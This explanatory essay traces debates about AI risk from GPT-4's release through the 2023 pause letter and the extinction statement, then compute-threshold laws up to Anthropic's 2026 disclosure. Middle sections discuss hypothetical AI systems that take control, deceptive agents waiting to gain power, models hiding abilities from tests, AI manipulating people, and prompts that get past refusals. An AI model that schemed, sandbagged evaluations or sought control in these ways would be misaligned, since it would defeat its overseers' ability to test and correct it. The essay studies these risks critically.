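Eight days after the release, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI. They cited its performance, often close to human level, on tasks ranging from mathematics, programming and law to questions about people's motives. They also gave it tasks it was unlikely to have seen before. In the best-known example, they asked the model, which had been trained only on text, to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable drawing.

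The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. The team mostly used examples it had chosen itself, and acknowledged that this approach was subjective and informal. It did not have full details of the training data, so it could not be sure which tasks were new to the model. Others would have found the examples hard to reproduce because the team used an early version of GPT-4 that was not available to the public. Whether GPT-4 counted as an early AGI also depended partly on the definition. The team used a broad description of intelligence that included planning and learning from experience, and reported that GPT-4 was weak at planning and largely unable to learn from experience.

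Bubeck and colleagues traced some of these weaknesses to next-token prediction. GPT-4 had trouble writing a short poem whose last line used the words of the first in reverse order, because it had to choose a first line that would still make sense backwards. It also made mistakes in short calculations such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 when it answered at once. It did much better when it wrote out the intermediate steps, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from answering too soon rather than from an inability to calculate. The poem was harder to fix this way, and they thought that reaching more general intelligence might require a method beyond predicting the next word.

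## 2023: the fear that the next increase in scale would be dangerous

In the four months after GPT-4's release, AI researchers argued in public about whether to stop building larger models. Tens of thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that machines might take control. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. People feared GPT-4's successors, because nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. Even Yudkowsky did not think GPT-4 itself was very dangerous.

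### March to July 2023

On 28 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of existing systems could continue.

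The institute wanted the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors, that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that this point had come.

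The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did Elon Musk and, according to The Decoder, three researchers at DeepMind. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer agreed to the pause.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that building a superhuman AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The AI could kill people simply because it was indifferent to them and had other uses for the matter they are made of. He thought ordinary trial and error would fail, because a lab might cross a critical threshold without noticing, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

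He called for these measures:

- Shut down the large computer clusters and ban large training runs everywhere, with no exception for governments or armies.
- Set a limit on training compute and lower it over the years as methods become more efficient.
- Track every AI chip sold.
- Be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

He later explained that he meant countries should carry out the airstrike even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation, not that they should launch a nuclear first strike. The limit on compute has to fall over time because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. If that amount halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the original limit and build a model that would once have needed eight times that limit.

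Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he gave his age, 75, and a change of mind as reasons. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but models like GPT-4 seemed to know a thousand times as much as any person, with far fewer connections than a brain. Copies of a model can also share what they learn at once, much faster than people can teach each other. Fortune (2023) reported that he now expected general-purpose AI within 20 years, having earlier forecast 20 to 50. He offered no solution. He said that it might be rational to stop, but that competition between companies and countries made that unlikely.

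On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to speak about the most severe risks, and a short statement might help. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of Meta's leaders had signed.

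On 5 July, OpenAI announced a research programme in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), warning that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The company admitted that its alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would not work on such a system, because people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. A new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike was to solve this problem in four years, using 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

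The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. Other AI systems would help people judge its work. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside the network. To test these methods, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether they were caught.

Yudkowsky had already attacked this idea in March, writing that a plan to have AI "do our AI alignment homework" should make any sensible person panic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said OpenAI had never explained whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5%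 a year for four years.

### The argument behind the fear

Most of these warnings rest on some version of the following argument:

1. Developers will keep training larger models with more compute, and the models will keep becoming more capable.
2. Some important abilities will appear without warning.
3. Some of those abilities could do enormous harm.
4. Tests may miss these abilities, and alignment methods may fail to control them, until it is too late.

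It follows that developers should not train the next model until they can show it will be safe. One dangerous ability is enough for this argument, but Yudkowsky claimed more. He expected AI to surpass people in general, and he thought a single failure would then be irreversible.

The Future of Life Institute accepted all four premises. In its letter, it described the labs as racing towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" and cited the GPT-4 report and Microsoft's "Sparks" paper as evidence of what the models could already do. Bengio and Russell helped with the letter and also signed the extinction statement, so they are the clearest examples of signatories who accepted the whole argument.

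Others shared only part of this fear. The extinction statement covers only the possible harm, not scale or timing, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and continue to train larger models. In July, OpenAI went further and conceded that its alignment methods would eventually fail, but it expected to have time to study the problem on weaker systems. Hinton signed the extinction statement and shared the worry about control, but he saw no realistic way to stop.

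Some people signed the pause letter for reasons other than fear of the next model. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who both signed, were known for doubting language models. Another signatory, a colleague of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had long been sceptical of AI doom. He said he signed because GPT-4 had made papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete just after researchers wrote them. The number of signatures therefore shows how many people wanted a slowdown, but not how many feared the next model.

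### Help with weapons and hacking

A model without goals of its own can still be dangerous if it helps someone who wants to do harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites a 2022 demonstration by researchers that a model built to design medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also included biological weapons in a list of dangers he sent to journalists.

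Next-token prediction could produce dangerous abilities because the training text contains scientific papers, computer code and reports of security flaws, which a model might combine into a new method. Post-training can teach the model to refuse, but the knowledge remains, and a user may find a prompt that gets around the refusal.

Alignment in the narrow sense of doing what the user wants does not help here, because the danger comes from the user. The developer has to make the model refuse some users and obey the rest, and must also know which abilities to restrict.

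Aaronson listed several events that he thought should count as warnings, such as a chatbot helping a hacker to find a flaw that the hacker then exploits, or helping a terrorist to make a weapon. A reader, Seth Finkelstein, replied by rewriting the list with "Internet search" in place of the chatbot. Terrorists and hackers can use search engines too, and nobody had proposed to pause those. The objection is fair for a model that only repeats what a search would find, since such a model adds little danger. But a search engine can't look at a failed attempt and explain what went wrong. To find out how much a model adds, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who have only the internet, and in early 2023 there was little evidence from such comparisons.

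### Turning a predictor into an agent

A language model produces text and then stops. Programmers can turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by running it in a loop. The best-known program of this kind in 2023 was Auto-GPT. Such programs work roughly like this:

1. The user types in a goal.
2. The program asks the model what to do next.
3. The program carries out the model's answer, for example by searching the web or running some code.
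4. The program saves the result, adds it to the prompt and returns to step 2.

The model still only predicts text, but the system as a whole acts on the world. Hinton worried about what would happen once such systems could set their own subgoals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over money, computers or people, so a capable system would soon identify gaining control as a good subgoal. It might gain that control by persuading people. Hinton said that models had been trained on Machiavelli and every novel, and he thought they would become very good at manipulating people.

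Auto-GPT itself was no threat. James Fodor, in *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* (2023), described how it got stuck in loops, failed to use what it knew about the situation and could not apply what it had learned to similar problems. He argued that plugging extra parts into a language model would not produce a competent agent, because how the parts of a mind fit together matters a great deal. He thought working this out would probably take decades.

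Those who were worried could reply that many of these failures came from unreliability, which larger models might reduce. Errors compound over a long task, so even a small gain in reliability at each step can turn frequent failure into frequent success. The same program might therefore fail with one model and work with the next, and a developer who tested the new model only by asking it questions would not notice.

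### Goals inside the predictor

Some researchers feared that a goal-seeking process might arise inside the network during pretraining, even without a program built around it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a pretrained model might be: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world used for prediction, an agent that wants to predict as well as possible in the long run, or a deceptive agent that predicts well only because it is waiting for a chance to gain power. All of these could make the same predictions in training, so developers can't tell from a low loss which one they have.

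Yudkowsky had given one reason for this fear in 2008. To predict a person well, a system sometimes has to decide what to pay attention to and what to think about next, with the goal of making an accurate prediction. Controlling the world's resources makes most goals easier to reach, so the part of the system that makes these decisions might try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the world. It learns from experience what its decisions do. In training, they have only ever changed the computation that leads to the next prediction, and the simplest explanation is that they never do anything else. To plan a takeover, it would need a much more complicated theory, in which its decisions can also affect the world outside the computer, and nothing it has seen would favour that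 theory. An accurate prediction is also a short-term goal, and taking over the world is a poor way to reach it.

Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer to a stranger argument. Paul Christiano suggested in 2016 that a good predictor's possible explanations for its data might include intelligent beings elsewhere sending it. The beings would send true data until the predictor relied on this explanation, and then a few false items that served their own interests. Christiano thought only that this argument might be right. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation predicts the same data without the beings, so the predictor should favor it.

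Their general argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes a system to imitate people well, and a system that took total control and accepted human extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person.

This reply is strong for a system that learns only to imitate people, but weaker for a model that developers have also trained with reinforcement learning (RL) or run in a loop like Auto-GPT's. Such a model has plenty of experience of its outputs changing things outside it, so an important step of the argument no longer holds. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. For a pure predictor, this was probably the least likely of the routes to disaster that people discussed in 2023.

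### Predicting a dangerous AI

Hubinger and colleagues, writing shortly before GPT-4 came out, were more worried about a predictor that works exactly as intended. They compared a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the process that collects text from the internet, and a prompt is evidence that a certain text has appeared in front of it. The model infers what kind of world would produce that text and predicts how the text continues.

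They considered a user who wants help with alignment, an example Millidge also used later. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote that the report offered a full solution, but the text contained only generalities. A better predictor would infer who or what could have written a real solution, which might be an AI rather than a person.

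They compare this to chess. An exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, the better the research a user asks for, the higher the probability the predictor assigns to an AI having written it, and that AI may be hostile.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a powerful deceptive AI existing next year. If that AI exists, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it will try to manipulate people by publishing whatever text the user has described. The chance that it both exists and publishes the text is then 1 in 10,000.

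| Text that the user asks for | Chance that people write it | Chance that the deceptive AI writes it | Probability that the AI is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good paper | Nearly 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| A full solution to alignment | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 91% |

The predictor assigns a low probability to the AI existing, but still treats it as the likely source of the solution, because people are even less likely to have written one. It would then imitate what a hostile AI would write. This does not require examples of such an AI in the training text or a superintelligent predictor. It would be unwise to follow the advice of a human researcher doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, and a machine's imitation would be no better.

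There was already a hint of the problem in GPT-3.5. When Hubinger and colleagues had it write an article about the future of AI, the model added at the end that an AI writer had written the article. They acknowledged that this version's fine-tuning may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

Other tests suggested that the full danger was still distant. The model often treated newspaper articles dated after 2022 as fakes, and seemed to write as if in its own time even when prompted for a text from the future. A model that treats texts from the future as fiction won't imitate the AIs it predicts will exist then, but it is also less useful, for the reason Millidge gave. Asking for a solution written today does not remove the risk, since such a solution is so unlikely that a secret superintelligence might again be the best explanation for it.

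The researchers suggested asking only for work that people could have done in a world without advanced AI, and marking all training text with its true date and source. They thought this was the safest known way to get work at or slightly above the human level from such models, but that it would not produce work far above that level. They also noticed that just asking for texts from the future does little to reduce the overall risk, because asking for them is safe if the predictor expects a future without hostile AIs, and people need the method least in that case.

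OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research needed this kind of output. The company intended to train its automated researcher with feedback rather than only prompt a base model, so the analysis may not apply directly. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models trained with reinforcement learning still behave like predictors.

### Would the danger come suddenly?

Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety when the letter came out. He did not sign it. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), put four questions to those who had:

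- Would the same reasons have stopped the printing press, radio and the internet?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
- How would anyone know that it was safe to start again?
- Had the signatories been calling GPT unimpressive until about a week earlier?

He admitted that Yudkowsky's followers could answer all of these questions. They would say that AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become to people what people are to orangutans. They would call a six-month pause far too short but better than nothing, and say that it will be safe to continue once researchers understand the systems well enough to explain mathematically why those systems will do no harm. They would also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive.

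Aaronson found this position consistent but did not accept its premises. In *AI safety* (2023), he wrote that an AI that was only slightly dangerous would probably give people time to recognise the problem. The fear of the next model therefore depends on a "sharp turn", in which one model is harmless and its successor can destroy humanity. He did not know how likely such a turn was, and noted that those who believed in it did not expect much evidence beforehand.

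The Stanford research on emergent abilities partly supports him, since it suggests that careful tests might show a danger approaching. But the steps between models are large enough that even steady improvement could make a system capable of an attack from one release to the next. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would also defeat the tests, even if those abilities had grown gradually.

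Aaronson also said that he could imagine one story in which GPT-5 ends the world and another in which it saves the world from human stupidity, and he saw no reason to call the first a thousand times more likely. A reader replied that the odds didn't need to be that high, because even a 50% chance of disaster would justify a halt. Much smaller chances could justify one too, particularly if developers take the risk repeatedly. If each new model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster over ten models would be about 18%. This calculation shows why a small risk would matter, but it doesn't establish that the risk exists, and nobody had a good way to estimate it.

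He also raised a practical problem known as overhang. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause in training, so progress might be faster and more sudden afterwards. If the compute a company can afford grows fourfold every year, the first training run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the one it replaced, and the first after a five-year pause could be about a thousand times as large. The problem is therefore small for the institute's proposal and potentially huge for a longer pause. Yudkowsky's plan avoids much of it by restricting the chips themselves, but this also makes the plan far harder to carry out.

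Other critics feared that China would use a pause to catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win a race to build something uncontrollable. Aaronson added that OpenAI's American rivals would benefit too, because a ban on anything beyond GPT-4 would hold OpenAI back while they caught up. Musk, the most famous signatory, was trying to build a competitor to OpenAI.

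### Would the models stop improving?

Fodor disputed the premise that models would keep becoming more capable. He thought that language models learn complicated associations between words but do not understand language as people do. In his view, they make up facts because they store true and false statements in the same way and have no notion of truth. They are also poor at combining familiar ideas according to abstract rules, and he doubted that a larger model of the same type would completely solve this.

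His claim about truth is too strong. The confidence of GPT-4's base model closely matched its accuracy, which would be unlikely if language models could not tell likely truths from inventions at all. This doesn't make the model reliable, but it suggests that invented facts come partly from what developers train the model to say.

Fodor also argued that growth would soon become unaffordable. If costs kept rising at the current rate, training a single model would cost tens of billions of dollars within about five years, while Apple's whole research budget was about $30 billion a year. Epoch AI had estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024 or 2025. Fodor therefore expected progress to slow markedly after a few years. He wrote that language models would almost certainly not match people across a wide range of tasks within five or ten years, though they might in 30 or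 50.

One reader thought companies would soon make the models reliable enough for many uses, perhaps 99.9% or 99.99% in ordinary conditions. The same reader asked whether it would be worse to prepare for rapid progress that never comes or to prepare for slow progress and be wrong.

Fodor's argument is also less reassuring about the next model than about distant ones. He allowed for several more years of growth at the existing pace, and the letter was about those years. A model can also help a hacker without matching people at most tasks. Fodor put dates on his predictions, so later events can test them, just as they can test the forecasts of the people he criticised.

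Yann LeCun of Meta publicly disagreed with the letter's premise. His name appeared on it at first, but PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the signature was fake, as was one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. His disagreement fits his argument that compounding errors prevent models that write one token at a time from ever becoming generally intelligent. If he is right, making them larger is not a step towards a machine that could take over. But the argument concerns only one type of model, and it does not rule out harm from the abilities these models do gain.

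### Harm from systems that are not intelligent

Marcus thought that language models lacked real understanding, yet he signed the letter. Aaronson found this baffling. He argued that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, then GPT-5 would presumably be smarter and therefore safer, and developers should hurry to build it.

Marcus's position was consistent, however. He held that an unreliable system can do great damage if millions of people use and trust it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but people may trust it more and use it for more important decisions, so the total harm can still rise. A better model can also write more convincing propaganda. These are good reasons to be careful about releasing models, but weaker reasons to stop training them, which is what the letter asked for.

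The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues refused to support the letter, even though it cited their own work. In 2021 they had written a well-known paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which put words together by probability and without any meaning. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. They were concerned about harm that was already happening:

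- Companies exploited workers and took other people's writing and art to build their products.
- Synthetic text and images were spreading, reproducing prejudice and making it harder to know what was true.
- A few people were gaining power at the expense of everyone else.

They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and hold them responsible for their products' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring present harm was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

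The institute replied that people could worry about both kinds of harm, and that it had supported laws against present harms. This is right in principle, and disclosure would have served both groups, since OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 also kept outsiders from checking the company's forecasts. But public attention is limited, and the two groups disagreed about whether the larger danger was real. Even strong evidence that language models harm people today doesn't show whether a future one could escape control.

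Aaronson objected that worries about misinformation and bias would have stopped many earlier inventions, because nobody can study a technology's social effects before people use it. This is an effective argument against a pause based on present harm, but a weaker one against Gebru and colleagues, who had asked for regulation but had not endorsed the pause.

### What would count as a warning

The institute wanted developers to wait until outside experts were confident that new systems would be safe, but neither it nor Yudkowsky described a test that a model could pass. Aaronson instead proposed agreeing in advance on "fire alarms", events that would trigger a response. Besides the cases of hacking and terrorism, he suggested a child's death after a chatbot gave the parents wrong medical advice, and a government using chatbots to mass-produce propaganda.

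Such a list would tell developers what to test for before a release. The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 were an early example, and Aaronson wanted many more of them. Forecasters could also try to predict whether the next model would be able to do anything on the list. If the trend from earlier models suggested that it would, this would be a clear reason to delay the release.

The proposal gives people who disagree about the distant future something they can settle now. But forecasts like OpenAI's could not predict an ability that smaller models lacked entirely, and the events on the list would serve as alarms only after somebody had been harmed. Aaronson's earlier alarms had included the first use of chatbots to cheat at school and the first suicide of a depressed person after talking to a chatbot. Both had happened by the time he wrote, and development had continued.

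The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and both Mitchell and Aaronson complained about this. Aaronson asked whether the phrase covered a model with the same number of parameters but more RL. The institute answered that most researchers considered the total compute used in training a good measure of a model's power, so a pause could apply to all training runs above some threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, but they often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. Governments soon began to use training compute in their rules.

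## 2023 to 2026: rules that measured danger by training compute

Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules that use training compute to identify the most powerful AI models. Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train, depending on the rule, have extra duties, such as testing them for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers relied on the scaling laws. If more compute makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, then compute gives a rough early measure of danger. But better training methods weaken the link between compute and danger. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI.

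### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, which the US State Department funded, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) set out a view that many people held that year. They wrote that the compute behind leading models was growing fourfold every year and was the main reason for the models' rapid improvement. They found it plausible that models trained at "the next level of computational scale" would bring risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. A government that accepted this needed a way to recognise the next generation of models, preferably before anyone trained them.

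*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators might use compute to decide which models to scrutinize. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can only test the model's abilities or count its users later. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will get a weaker model unless its methods improve. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

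Heim and Koessler did not think compute measured danger accurately, since some large models may be harmless and some small ones harmful. They wanted governments to use a compute threshold only as a first filter, with safeguards then chosen based on tests of the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because compute is a guide to a model's abilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to risk.

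### GPT-4 and the two thresholds

The approximation from the scaling-law papers, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a model's training compute. OpenAI has never published the figures for GPT-4, but an unconfirmed leak in July 2023 described a model that used about 280 billion parameters for each token and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. (The whole model was several times larger, but only part of it was active at a time, and only the active part counts.) This gives:

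6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same, at 2.1 × 10²⁵. The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-3 and the two thresholds. For each threshold, the table shows the model that would just reach it if trained at DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model or threshold | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
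| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.015 |
| EU threshold | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10²⁵ | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 280 billion active | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| US, California and New York threshold | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 10²⁶ | 4.8 |

The EU threshold was therefore low enough to include GPT-4, while the American one was meant for its successors. If compute had kept growing fourfold every year, a developer would have needed only about 13 months to go from GPT-4's level to 10²⁶. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had exceeded that threshold by February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4's release.

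### What the rules required

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first of these rules. According to Heim and Koessler, a company had to notify the government if it was training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order did not let the government block a model. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so the main threshold had probably never applied to a finished model.

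The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a lower threshold and demands more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then:

- notify the European Commission
- test the model, and assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This flexibility matters because a model trained with little compute can still be dangerous.

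California's legislature first passed SB 1047, a bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and a law about the largest ones could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes as narrower. Newsom had criticised SB 1047's focus on large models, but SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes.

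Under SB 53, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report certain serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later rules.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The version that New York's legislature first passed also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, even if the smaller model took far less than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois followed with a similar law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating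 the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three state laws.

### Policies based on tested abilities

Meanwhile, AI companies had begun writing policies that tied safeguards to what a model could do. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each policy named dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and required stronger protections if tests showed that a model had them.

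Anthropic modelled its original safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025, it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological or similar weapon. The decision rested on test results rather than training compute, so a much smaller model with the same results would have needed the same protections.

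These companies used compute to decide when to test. In the first versions of their safety frameworks, OpenAI planned new tests whenever "effective compute" had doubled, Anthropic whenever it had grown fourfold and Google DeepMind whenever it had grown sixfold. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra operations. If a developer doubles its raw compute and makes training twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A company can run experiments to compare its new methods with its old ones, while a government would have to rely on the company's results.

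The developers' policies also had weaknesses. Tests can miss an ability, and developers can run them only after much of the training is done. The companies also choose their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is explicitly voluntary, and its changelog lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. California's law combines the two approaches. It uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must publish a plan, and the plan must explain how the developer will recognise dangerous abilities.

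### The case against compute thresholds

Critics objected to the thresholds from the start. In a 2024 paper, the AI researcher Sara Hooker doubted that compute was a good measure of risk and warned that thresholds could soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked how modest a role the thresholds played. They were a first filter, which can make mistakes as long as later tests correct them. This is a good answer when the filter selects a harmless model for unnecessary testing, but a weaker one when it misses a dangerous model, because the rule then requires no tests that could reveal the mistake.

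Algorithmic progress makes this second kind of mistake more common. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 times the compute of the EU threshold, so if the compute needed for a given performance halved every year, developers could build an equally good model below the threshold after about 13 months. Harris and colleagues noted in 2023 that a better method, once known, costs nothing extra to apply. They thought better methods might take AI past ordinary human performance in nearly every field without more compute. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave governments time to adjust.

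Training compute could also understate the effect of post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pretraining compute would, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the compute of pretraining. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 1% more for post-training would stay below the EU threshold, but the finished model could perform like one pretrained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP without post-training.

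They still recommended leaving post-training out of the count because the scaling laws described only pretraining, the extra compute was small, and other companies might fine-tune the same model many times. The EU counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic training data. California's definition also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These broader definitions have held up better because reinforcement learning later took a much larger share of compute. But they can't solve the underlying problem that a given amount of compute can bring very different gains depending on how a developer uses it.

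Heim and Koessler also argued that the thresholds might need to rise over time, because models above the line might turn out to be harmless, society might learn to defend itself, and cheaper chips would bring ever smaller companies under the rules. A government therefore could not simply lower the number on a fixed schedule. California requires its technology department to review the definition every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027.

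### Anthropic's disclosure

An early sign suggested that good models might need less compute than outsiders assumed. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick published a correction, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2025.

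On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that the models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish had been a lead author on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which was part of the reason governments began measuring compute.

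Some frontier models of 2026 used less than five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, and if the largest runs had kept growing fourfold every year, by 2026 they would have used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-4, or more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so that models' abilities could improve faster even if training runs did not grow much.

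His statement covers only "most" of the models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of AI models, pointed this out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He thought Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. The models below that threshold would then be some of the earlier Opus models. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed.

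Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, whose training compute would not necessarily be counted in Opus 4.8's total. The total for a training run also excludes the many experiments a company runs to find better methods. McCandlish's figure is therefore strong evidence that a frontier model can fall below the legal threshold, but weaker evidence that a company with little compute could have developed the same model from scratch.

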